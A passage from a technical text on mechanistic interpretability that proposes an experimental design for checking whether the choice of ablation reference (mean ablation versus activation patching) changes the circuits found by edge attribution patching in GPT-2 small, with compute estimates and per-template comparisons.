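The approximation needs its own comparison because its error can be large and can change with the reference. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which introduced EAP for finding circuits, plotted EAP scores against exact patching scores and found an $R^2$ of only 0.27. If EAP-IG were accurate for mean ablation but not for patching, the two references could produce different circuits even if their exact rankings were identical.

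A workable version might use four templates, three references and 20 separate samples of 200 prompts per template, with the same samples for every reference. With five steps, EAP-IG would need 240,000 gradient evaluations. Patching every edge of GPT-2 small on the same prompts would take about 1.6 billion forward passes, so the exact check should cover only edges near the boundary of the circuit, chosen in a separate pilot. Checking 100 such edges on 2,000 prompts under all three references would take 600,000 passes.

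For each template, the analyst would then compare the boundary gap between references, using paired differences across the 20 samples as with shared seeds. The analyst would also check the gap's sign under each reference. The results for each template should stay separate, because an average over all the prompts would hide a case where the reference matters for one template but not another.

Any circuits that still differ should go through a transfer test under both references. A circuit found with mean ablation might fail under patching because it lacks an edge, or because the faithfulness test uses different replacement values. This problem also affects methods that rank components without corrupted prompts. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks a model's components from gradients over paraphrased prompts, with no reference, but evaluates the ranking by replacing the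 top components with corrupted activations.
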